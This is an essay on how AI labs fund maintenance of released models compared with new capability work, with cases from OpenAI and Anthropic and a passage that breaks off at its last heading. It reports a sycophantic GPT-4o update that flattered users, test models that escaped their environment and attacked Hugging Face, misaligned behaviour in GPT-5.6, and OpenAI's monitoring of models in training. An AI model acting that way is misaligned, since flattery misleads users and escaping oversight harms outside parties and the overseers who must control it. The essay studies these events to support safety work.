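# How AI labs fund and value maintenance compared with building new models

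## What maintenance means at an AI lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are best known for capability development, the research and training runs that make the next model able to do more. Maintenance is the recurring work that keeps a released model and its safeguards working as the lab intends. It includes catching people who use the model for fraud, replacing safety tests the model has outgrown, and repairing faults that nobody noticed before launch. Maintenance competes with capability development for engineers, chips and executives' attention.

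### One model from training to retirement

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026. The model is a good example because one of its updates went wrong in public, and OpenAI then explained its procedures at some length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and becomes a base model, with broad knowledge but no set way of responding. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much weight each one gets. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether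 it is safe and whether users like it.

People outside the training teams also contribute to this stage. At Anthropic, workers from external data platforms compare answers and try to provoke bad ones, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) Anthropic's Safeguards team, whose main job is to prevent misuse, discusses with the fine-tuning teams which behaviors the model should and shouldn't have, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

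OpenAI next runs automated tests of the candidate model's mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also talk to it, which staff call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test mostly for harms that a malicious user could cause, and a bad result can block the launch. If the model still looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and studies their ratings and habits. Internal and external red teams also attack the most advanced models to find their weaknesses.

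Someone then has to decide whether to release the update. In April 2025 OpenAI faced this decision with an update to GPT-4o. Among other changes, the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. OpenAI launched the update based on the test results and user feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

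OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging people toward impulsive acts. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

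OpenAI replaced GPT-4o gradually. It withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected that they needed more time and preferred the older model's warmth. It later set February 13, 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI kept the model available to outside developers who build on its systems, so some maintenance continued after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

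### Three kinds of maintenance

IEEE's *Software maintenance* divides maintenance into four categories: corrective (repairing faults found after release), preventive (finding latent faults before they cause failures), adaptive (keeping a product working as its surroundings change), and perfective (improving it beyond the original specification). The international standard behind these categories (ISO, 2022) excludes daily operations such as backups and system administration. That boundary is too narrow for an AI model. Closing an abuser's account repairs no code, but a lab can't enforce its rules without such work.

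**Policy enforcement** means detecting and acting on uses that break a lab's rules. Suppose a ChatGPT user seems to be planning an attack. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an automated filter flags the conversation. A trained reviewer then reads it in context, including what came before and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer investigation, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

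Most cases don't go this far. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response is a warning or a blocked reply. As an intermediate step, Anthropic uses a filter that adds instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation when it detects possible spam or malware. Anthropic also employs investigators who look for abuse that shows up only across many conversations and watch hacker forums for signs of it.

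Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, or about 3,800 a day. It received 35,000 appeals and reversed roughly 1,000 of those bans. For the second half of the year, the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic as reporting 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period, which could mean that the bans were accurate or that the appeals got little attention. The totals alone don't show which. They also don't separate bans that a person decided from bans that software issued, which makes it hard to estimate how much labor enforcement takes.

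**Evaluation refresh** means replacing or extending safety tests that newer models have outgrown. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are safer. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on Anthropic's test of how reliably a model handles requests that break the rules, a result that *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* describes as saturated. A later model could score at most 0.22 percentage points higher, however much safer it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the line, Claude Opus 4.6, included new and harder tests of its safeguards.

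Maintenance is fairly laborious. In September 2026, Anthropic replaced a test of whether Claude would help with covert influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, with a broader one. For tests of this type, the company's policy experts write the persona, aims and tactics of a pretend user, and an older Claude model plays the part. The new test has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help toward a harmful end now counts as a failure.

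A test that has become too easy can also leave a lab unable to apply its own rules. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could run a deceptive influence campaign with almost no human oversight. To check whether a model has reached it, the company gives a version with reduced safety training a campaign to run in a simulated social media environment. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, against 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor. These scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish ability levels around the threshold. Success at fooling simulated targets also may not carry over to real people. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive and began developing a successor test.

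**Post-release fixes** are rollbacks, patches or retraining that correct a fault found after a model is in use. In the GPT-4o episode, the change to the system prompt took effect fastest and removed much of the harm, the rollback took a day, and OpenAI planned longer-term changes to its training methods. It also began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. The rollback was corrective maintenance, while the new tests were preventive maintenance, which a lab could neglect even if it corrects faults quickly.

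### Upkeep is not the same thing as safety

Discussions of how labs treat safety tend to run two distinctions together. One is between new work and upkeep. The other is between work done for safety and work done for commercial reasons. They cut across each other, which gives four combinations:

| | New work | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | A new alignment method, i.e. a new way to make models act as intended | A refreshed misuse test |
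| **Commerce** | A new product | Server reliability |

The influence-operations test of September 2026 belongs in the top right, and Anthropic's November launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in the bottom left.

Real work doesn't always fit into one cell. The faulty GPT-4o update was meant to add fresher data and make better use of feedback, which could count as either perfective maintenance or a new product. Sycophancy is hard to place on the other axis. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem of a server outage, except that what had failed was a personality. Before April 2025, OpenAI had in effect treated personality as a matter of product quality, so concerns about it could not block a launch as a failed safety evaluation could. Afterwards, the company promised to let behavior problems block launches in the same way.

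A lab can therefore cut safety research without cutting maintenance. Safety research is the search for new methods of making models safe. If a lab dissolved a team of alignment researchers, its filters would still run the next morning and its reviewers would still have cases to review. Different teams often do the two kinds of work. In Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, for example, research teams investigate possible future risks, while the Safeguards team tests the usage policies with outside experts.

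Conversely, a lab can fund the research but lack the maintenance. When OpenAI launched the April update, it had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, both closely related to sycophancy. None of that research had yet become a routine test that a model had to pass.

Maintenance and research are not completely separate, however. Anthropic notes that designing its enforcement filters takes machine learning research. If a lab stopped doing such research, its maintenance would presumably suffer once attackers learned to evade the existing filters. So a research cut is weak evidence about maintenance in the short run and somewhat better evidence in the long run.

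### What to count

Maintenance requires staff, computing power, money, time before launch and the authority to delay a launch. Regulators have started to ask about some of these. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires that a lab's risk managers have staff, money, computing power and access to information. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, drew mainly on the code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). This sample document has a heading for the "allocation of appropriate resources", but the main difficulty is deciding how much is appropriate.

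Maintenance staff are hard to count because one job can include both new work and upkeep. A job that Anthropic advertised in March 2026 combined designing guardrails for conversations about chemical weapons and explosives with monitoring them and responding to alarms, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*. Maintenance also takes computing power, because filters have to read what users write and what the model answers. Anthropic puts the load at trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and says it has to limit the overhead. The time between releases can also be short. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, which left less than ten weeks to update a test between the two.

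The power to delay a launch is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in any budget. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had jobs and access to the model before launch, but they couldn't veto the release. More testers with the same authority might well have led to the same decision.

Standing is the prestige of a kind of work. It shows in pay, in titles, in who gets credit and promotion, and in whose opinion counts when a decision is close. Comparisons of pay can easily mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* puts the pay of Anthropic's enforcement analysts in the mid to upper $200,000s, and mentions an OpenAI research job on biological and chemical risks with a base salary of up to $445,000. The gap may suggest that labs pay more for research than for upkeep, but it is weak evidence because the companies are different and the larger figure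 is a maximum. Since both jobs are in safety, the comparison doesn't show how pay for safety work compares with pay for commercial work.

People disagree about whether frontier labs give maintenance too little of these resources, and too little status, compared with capability development. One view is that they do, much as historians of technology say that societies overrate novelty and underrate upkeep. Another is that maintenance is built into research and product work, so anyone who looks for a separate budget or team will undercount it. A third is that the comparison is misplaced, because repair after the fact is the wrong model of safety for systems whose worst failures might be impossible to repair.

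## The case that labs undervalue maintenance

The case that frontier labs neglect maintenance draws on two older bodies of work, neither about AI. Historians of technology developed the innovation critique, which holds that societies overrate novelty and underrate upkeep, and their work mostly explains why upkeep has low prestige. Management researchers explain why even a competent manager might cut maintenance. They studied factories and refineries where cutting prevention raised output briefly but then caused problems for years.

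### Novelty and use

The historian David Edgerton thinks the usual timelines of technology, which list inventions such as flight in 1903 and nuclear power in 1945, mislead people about which technologies matter and when. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he complained that most English-language historians of technology studied innovation and confused it with technology as a whole. In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), he wrote a history of technology in use.

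Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to the alternatives, and Britain burned more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles each year than cars. Horses contributed more to Nazi Germany's conquests than the V-2 rocket did. In 2004, a 1950s bomber carried NASA's X-43A into the air for a flight at about seven times the speed of sound. Pilots had flown almost as fast in the 1960s, though one newspaper responded to the X-43A's flight by hailing a century of steady advance.

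Edgerton also writes that most scientists and engineers have always operated and maintained things, though they present themselves as creators. In the mailing-list thread *What Do Engineers Do All Day?*, a contributor who had worked in four industries endorsed a survey that put 70% of Swedish engineers in operations and maintenance.

If 70% of engineers already do upkeep, then upkeep isn't obviously short of labor, however little historians write about it. This makes Edgerton's work harder to use against AI labs. Economics has a similar mismatch between attention and spending. Schmitz (1999), in *Maintenance and Repair*, notes that standard models of economic growth ignore the upkeep of equipment and buildings, although a Canadian survey showed that spending on it was large compared with investment in new capital. Edgerton gives good evidence that people pay too little attention to maintenance,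 but this doesn't show that they spend too little on it.

*Hail the maintainers* (Vinsel and Russell, 2016) comes closer to a claim about spending, with a subtitle that says capitalism "excels at innovation but is failing at maintenance". Vinsel and Russell's project started partly as a joke about *The Innovators*, Walter Isaacson's history of computing. They imagined a rival volume about the bureaucrats, standards engineers and introverts who made technologies that mostly work, according to Scientific American's *What's So Great about Innovation?*

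Vinsel and Russell offer three arguments for valuing maintenance. First, innovation is only a small part of technology, since people still use electric fans and car parts that have hardly changed in a century. Second, societies depend on basic infrastructure, which Americans tend to notice when it fails, as after the fatal Amtrak crash near Philadelphia in 2015. Third, most labor goes into keeping things running. They still see value in invention, and concede that over the twentieth century open societies that celebrated novelty did better than closed ones that defended uniformity.

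The book *The Innovation Delusion* (2020) develops this argument and separates real innovation from "innovation-speak", the habit of praising novelty for its own sake. In an interview with Gordon-Farleigh (2020), also titled *The Innovation Delusion*, co-author Vinsel used Google's counts of words in digitized books to date the rise of "innovation" to the years after the Second World War. Innovation-speak sounds optimistic, but a review in International Policy Digest quotes the authors calling it "the rhetoric of fear". The point about fear is probably the part of the book that fits AI labs best, because each lab has rivals it could fall behind. However, word counts are weak evidence about budgets, and a train crash shows that one system failed without showing that its owners spent too little on upkeep in general.

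### Repair as skilled and invisible work

In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson (2014) argues that an invention has limited effect until other people extend it, adapt it and keep it working. He rejects the view, often held, that invention is the creative part of technology and repair the dull part that comes later. He asks what scholars would notice if they started from breakdown instead of design.

Jackson's main example is shipbreaking. By some estimates, 80% of the world's commercial fleets end up on beaches in Bangladesh or India, and scrapped ships supply 80% of Bangladesh's domestic steel industry. Workers with nothing more advanced than blowtorches can take apart a modern freighter in weeks. Jackson also draws on the historian Janet Abbate's account of the early internet, whose engineers repeatedly ran into the limits of existing protocols and worked around them. Some of the properties people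 now admire in the internet came from those workarounds.

Jackson asks whether repairers might know things that designers and users don't. Denis, Florentin and Pontille, in *Maintenance and Its Knowledges*, ask a similar question about routine upkeep, which they think scholars have explored less than breakdown. MacIver (2020), in *From Maintaining to Making*, illustrates the idea with a mechanic, who maintains a specific car, with its own history and modifications, rather than cars in general. Something similar may be true of AI models, since OpenAI's staff recognized GPT-4o's flattery only after watching that model in use.

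Designers can also make repair easy or hard. In 2012 Apple released a laptop with its battery glued to the case and its memory soldered in. Jackson quotes a repair specialist who called it the least repairable laptop his firm had ever taken apart. A lab makes a comparable choice when it decides whether to keep the previous version of a model ready to run.

Jackson links low visibility to low reward, using the example of professors and night cleaners on an American campus. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. Other people judge it by indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the setting determines which indicators count. Talking About Organizations summarizes three situations they describe, in which people see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither. In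 the first, a domestic servant may clean a room while her employers talk as if nobody else were there. They can see the clean room but treat her as what Star and Strauss call a "non-person".

The results of policy enforcement are hard to see because it works by preventing harm. Executives can see a new model's test scores and launch announcement, but when a filter stops a fraud, they see little more than a count of banned accounts.

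Making such work more visible isn't always an improvement. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains Star and Strauss's article, points out that revealing work can have drawbacks. If enforcement teams published a detailed account of how they catch abusers, it would help abusers avoid detection.

### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe a mechanism that could leave too little time for maintenance, which low prestige doesn't do by itself. They did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies so often adopt a proven method of improvement and get nothing from it.

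In their model, "capability" means how much an organization produces per hour of work, not what an AI model can do. Output depends on capability and hours worked. Time spent on improvement and upkeep raises capability after a delay. Without upkeep, capability declines as machines wear out and procedures become obsolete.

Suppose output falls short of a target and managers press people to work harder. People skip breaks and stay late, and once they have no more spare time, they take hours from upkeep. This leaves more time for production, so output rises immediately and the gap closes. Repenning and Sterman call this the shortcuts loop. But skipping upkeep erodes capability, so output later drops, the gap reopens, and people have even less time for upkeep. This is the reinvestment loop, which can also work in people's favor when better upkeep frees time for still more upkeep.

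Postponing preventive maintenance is a trap because the savings come before the costs. At first, the machines run more and cost less. The added expense comes months or years later, when other possible causes have accumulated and the supervisor who postponed the work may have a different job.

Managers then tend to blame the workers. People look for causes close to the problem, and an operator who makes defective parts is closer to it than a maintenance visit cancelled last year. Pressuring workers also appears to work. In the paper's illustration, a manager needs six more hours of productive effort per worker each week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls again, the manager concludes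 that workers are slacking again.

Workers often make this worse by hiding what they have cut. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's defects would be found first. People who rescue troubled projects get promoted and later promote others like themselves. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company.

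The theory grew out of two improvement projects at one carmaker, which Repenning and Sterman describe in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*. They report seeing the same dynamics in almost every organization they studied. Their most detailed evidence about maintenance, however, comes from two companies that got out of the trap.

In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the best companies in the chemical industry, yet its uptime was 10–15% lower. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of problem to cost cuts like those that followed the 1973 oil crisis. A plant has to fix critical equipment when it breaks, so a maintenance manager with a smaller budget can cut only the preventive work. Breakdowns then increase, and mechanics leave planned maintenance to deal with them.

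A team at Du Pont built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game in which players ran a plant and could see the results of neglect within hours. About 1,200 people had attended the workshop by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the program, the time between pump failures rose by 12% with every doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants that didn't adopt it, the time between failures rose by 5% with every doubling, and costs rose by 7%.

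BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio had also cut costs, and it took up the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, and in 1996 BP announced that it would close the refinery. The employees who stayed continued the program, and the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. Another company bought the refinery in 1998 for $215 million. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The change saved $1.5 million a year.

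These are success stories, and the Lima figures come largely from presentations about the refinery's own program. The Du Pont comparison is better evidence because it includes plants that didn't take part. But if plants could choose whether to join, those that did may have had more energetic managers.

A company in the trap can have a large maintenance budget, as Du Pont did, because it is paying for breakdowns. Similarly, an AI lab that doubles its enforcement staff might be investing in prevention or struggling to keep up with incidents, and its headcount would be the same in either case.

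### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the delay works at a lab. A team spends 80 hours a week preparing launches and 20 refreshing safety tests, which keeps the tests' coverage of known risks at 100%. When a manager moves the 20 hours to launch work, the time spent on launches rises by 25% in the first week.

Suppose coverage decays by 5% a week when nobody maintains it. After *n* weeks, 0.95ⁿ of the original coverage remains, which is 54% after twelve weeks. Suppose also that each percentage point of missing coverage lets through enough faults to add half an hour of emergency fixes to the team's week.

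| Weeks after the move | Coverage | Hours on emergency fixes | Hours on launch work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 81% | 9 | 91 |
| 8 | 66% | 17 | 83 |
| 12 | 54% | 23 | 77 |

A manager who checks after a month sees 91 hours of launch work a week, up from 80, and the decision looks good. The advantage disappears at about week ten. After about five months, the team has done less launch work in total than if it had left the tests alone.

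Restoring the testing time is also unpleasant. If the manager returns 20 hours to the tests in week ten, the team still has about 20 hours of emergency fixes to do, so launch work drops to 60 hours, a quarter less than before the manager cut testing. The same thing happened at BP's refinery when its costs rose by 30%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of decay. At 1% a week, coverage would still be 89% after twelve weeks, and the team would stay ahead each week for nearly a year. Real coverage presumably declines unevenly. It might hold for months and then fall suddenly when a new model can do something that no test covers.

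### Technical debt in machine learning

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the future work that a team takes on when it picks a quick solution over a sound one. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning makes such debt especially easy to build up. The paper is now dated, since they wrote it seven years before ChatGPT, about systems for tasks such as filtering spam and choosing which ads to show.

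"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by Google researchers, points out that the code that does the learning is a small part of a working system. Engineers also have to collect and check the data, run the model for users and monitor the results. The paper suggests that 95% of the code in a mature system might just connect other pieces together.

It is also hard to change one part of such a system without affecting the rest. If engineers alter one input, training may change how much weight the model gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The outside world changes too, so the cutoff an engineer chose for marking email as spam may be wrong once the model has trained on new data. Ordinary software tests can miss the problem because the code still runs as written.

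OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which changed the model's personality by accident, looks like a later case of this entanglement.

Sculley and colleagues urged teams to reward people for removing unneeded complexity and improving monitoring as much as for raising a model's accuracy. Presumably, teams weren't already doing this. The argument drew on engineering experience and didn't measure the harm from technical debt, but interview studies have since recorded similar complaints from machine-learning workers that unglamorous work is undervalued.

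### From refineries to AI labs

A chemical plant and an AI lab differ in ways that matter for the capability trap.

In a plant, the same mechanics do repairs and preventive work, so an urgent repair takes hours directly from prevention. Some labs have separate maintenance staff, so pressure to launch a model doesn't automatically take people away from reviewing flagged conversations, although executives could still decide to hire fewer reviewers. The comparison with a plant fits better where the same people do both kinds of work. For example, the same specialists may test a new model before launch and update the tests afterwards. Someone in a combined job like that, or like the guardrail job that Anthropic advertised, faces much the same choice as a mechanic at Du Pont.

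Labs also replace some models within months, while a refinery can run for a century. A lab could reasonably neglect a model that it is about to withdraw. In the invented example, the team comes out ahead if the whole system is retired within about five months. Schmitz found that maintenance and new investment partly substitute for each other, and replacing an AI model with the next version may well be the cheapest way to fix it.

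However, a lab keeps its filters, test suites, review tools and staff expertise when it retires a model. Replacing models quickly probably makes these outdated sooner, since each new model can outgrow some of the tests. Repenning and Sterman say that improvements fade faster in organizations where products and people change quickly. Short model lifetimes therefore strengthen the case for maintaining what successive models share, even though they weaken the case for maintaining any one model.

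The trap also requires steady pressure for output, and labs face plenty of it. Senior managers at a factory can lower the target they set, but a lab's target depends partly on its rivals, and a lab that slows down to catch up on maintenance may lose customers to one that doesn't. But companies can also lose customers by neglecting maintenance. Repenning and Sterman describe chemical plants that lost business after they became known for unreliable deliveries.

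Whether AI labs undervalue a given kind of maintenance probably depends on who gets hurt when it is neglected. Paying customers notice when a model stops working or starts flattering them. They are less likely to notice that it helped someone else defraud a stranger. If that's right, competition should protect server reliability fairly well but policy enforcement rather badly, so a lab's good uptime would be weak evidence that it enforces its rules.

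The premise that is hardest to transfer from factories to AI labs is that neglect eventually becomes visible. A failed pump stops a production line, but a safety test that no longer covers the relevant risk can keep producing reassuring scores, and misuse that no filter catches may never enter the lab's records. This makes shortcuts even more tempting than in a factory. It also means that part of the mechanism no longer applies, because a fault creates emergency work only if somebody finds it. In the invented example, a team that never discovered its missed faults would keep its 100 hours of launch work indefinitely, and other people would suffer the consequences.

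So a lab that neglects maintenance might look calm, unlike Du Pont, where mechanics were overworked and breakdowns were constant. An outsider looking for exhausted staff and a rising number of incidents could easily miss the problem, and a lab with many recorded incidents might simply be better at finding them.

The trap seems most plausible for updating evaluations, because the people who do it may also work on launches and neglect is hard to see. It seems least plausible for faults that annoy paying users. None of this shows that labs are in the trap. A lab could answer that it builds maintenance into its research and product work, so launching a model and maintaining its safeguards don't compete in the way the theory assumes.

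### Objections to the critique

Maintenance can preserve things that shouldn't exist. Jackson raises this objection, citing the repair routines that kept Nazi Germany's war production going. Vinsel and Russell warn against replacing one set of heroes with another. They also argue that novelty has no value in itself, noting that crack cocaine was a highly innovative product in the 1980s. Maintenance has no value in itself either, since a lab with excellent enforcement might keep a model on the market that it should have withdrawn.

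Jackson has a decent reply, as do Vinsel and Russell. They ask people to consider what a technology is for before praising its invention or upkeep. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* similarly argues that politics and culture have always shaped maintenance. The reply won't satisfy someone who thinks a lab should never have released a particular model. But if the model is in use anyway, people its users might defraud are still better off with a working filter.

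Another objection is that nobody can draw a clear line between repair and invention. Repairers often alter what they repair, and according to *The Persistence of Technology*, some scholars call such repairs incremental innovations. MacIver quotes Edgerton as saying that many firms moved from maintaining a technology to manufacturing it and then to innovating, although others never got past maintenance. Anthropic's new influence-operations test illustrates the difficulty, since it kept an existing safeguard current but also required new design work.

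Jackson would accept all of this. He thinks creativity is spread much more widely than prestige, and if repair involves invention, its low prestige is even harder to justify. That argument works for prestige but is less helpful for comparing budgets, because a lab that wants to look diligent can describe much of its research as upkeep.

Finally, *Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, published on a libertarian website, replies to Vinsel and Russell that central planners are no better than the market at deciding how much to spend on upkeep. That may well be true, but companies can fall into the capability trap without government involvement and get out of it without a central planner. Du Pont and BP were private companies with competitors and strong financial reasons to maintain their plants properly, yet workers at BP's Lima plant watched butane burn for eight years.

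## The case that maintenance is built into research and products

The view that labs build maintenance into their other work has some formal support. Anthropic's legal purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The phrase doesn't commit the company to any particular budget, so better evidence comes from how labs organize the work, what their customers pay for, how quickly they replace models and how much of the labor they hand to AI.

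### Safety staff inside research teams

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended integrating safety work with research when the company put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. He told Zeff, a reporter at Wired, that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". His memo to staff said safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also argued for "deeper integration" of safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

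The GPT-4o episode illustrates why timing matters. The expert testers could raise their doubts only after OpenAI had trained the update on users' thumbs-up clicks. Someone on the training team who knew about the company's research on emotional reliance could have questioned the use of those clicks earlier. At that stage OpenAI would have had to change a training plan, which is easier than holding back a finished model with good test scores.

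Integration also makes maintenance harder to count. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company then expanded its monitoring of models in training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses, which a count of safety staff would miss.

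The main objection is that when everyone shares responsibility for safety, nobody may have a complete view of the risks or the power to stop a launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, raised the concern about the lack of a complete view after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. That gives one person an overview, but under the July arrangement that person reports to an executive who also runs research. A request to delay a model therefore goes to someone with a stake in finishing it.

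A written rule could partly make up for having no independent person to object. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies which safeguards the company must have in place before it continues developing a model with dangerous capabilities. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model in the Hugging Face incident seemed to have reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. If he was right, OpenAI had a suitable rule but didn't apply it in time.

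However, the models' escape also counts against the older arrangement of a separate team, because OpenAI still had its catastrophic-risk team when it happened. Brockman later wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. An integrated organization can evidently stop its own work. But this pause followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence that safety staff could delay a launch under normal circumstances. Records of launches they delayed or changed without an incident would be much better evidence for integration.

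Repeated faults in areas that no team covered would be evidence against the view that maintenance is built into research and products. OpenAI may already be one example. Before the incident, it concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools.

### Customers who can leave

The commercial argument is that labs have a reason to maintain their models even if no one there cares about upkeep for its own sake, because a company that builds its product on an AI model loses money when the model fails and can switch to another provider. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers among the risks to the company's stability. inter.capital, writing for investors, counts reliability and a steady flow of published safety research among Claude's attractions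 for regulated industries.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI was working on the guardrails, oversight and tracking that businesses would need for AI agents that operate a computer. He also said that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers from other work to securing its own systems.

One problem is that customers don't always dislike a fault. Trial users, for example, approved of the flattering GPT-4o. Another is that the victims of misuse may not be customers. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, thinks competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, according to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. A lab that adds a strict filter bears all the drawbacks, including legitimate requests blocked by mistake, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

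Anthropic's share filing somewhat supports Cappos's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. But companies have good reason to sound ordinary to investors, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up.

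The Hugging Face attack complicates both sides' arguments. The victim was an outside company, yet OpenAI delayed its own research at what it called great cost, so harm to others can lead to spending. But Hugging Face is well known and could identify its attacker, whereas someone who loses their savings to a chatbot-written scam probably never learns which model wrote the messages.

Comparing how quickly labs fix different faults would be a fair test of the commercial argument. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout. If labs block new fraud techniques about as quickly after learning of them, customer pressure probably isn't the only reason they fix faults. If those techniques keep working for months, the argument holds only for faults that paying users can see.

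### Replacing a model instead of repairing it

If a fault takes three weeks to repair and the lab will replace the model in ten, the repair gives seven weeks of benefit. The engineers might do more good by working on the next model if training it would remove the fault anyway. These numbers are fairly realistic, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

Brockman told Stratechery that during 2026 OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that show its models how the company likes things done. When they tried Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, a number of these skills made its work worse. He compared them to training wheels. Anyone who had spent the summer keeping all the skills up to date would have wasted some of that effort.

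But those skills were instructions for doing ordinary work, and Brockman said in the same answer that labs still need to build controls. A safeguard is also useful for longer if it works on more than one model. In the example above, a filter that takes three weeks to build gives 47 weeks of benefit instead of seven if it works on five successive models. Old models can also stay in use, as GPT-4o did among outside developers, and a lab still has to enforce its rules on them.

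A new model can also be worse in some respects. According to Zeff, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, launched in July 2026, showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with its earlier models. A more capable model may also need more upkeep. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, rather than only during training and evaluations.

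A lab could easily test whether replacing a model counts as maintenance by listing the model's known faults and checking the next model for each of them. If most of the faults disappeared without anyone working on them, replacement would deserve to count. If they kept coming back, or if each new model introduced as many faults as it removed, the lab would only be postponing its repairs.

### AI doing the upkeep

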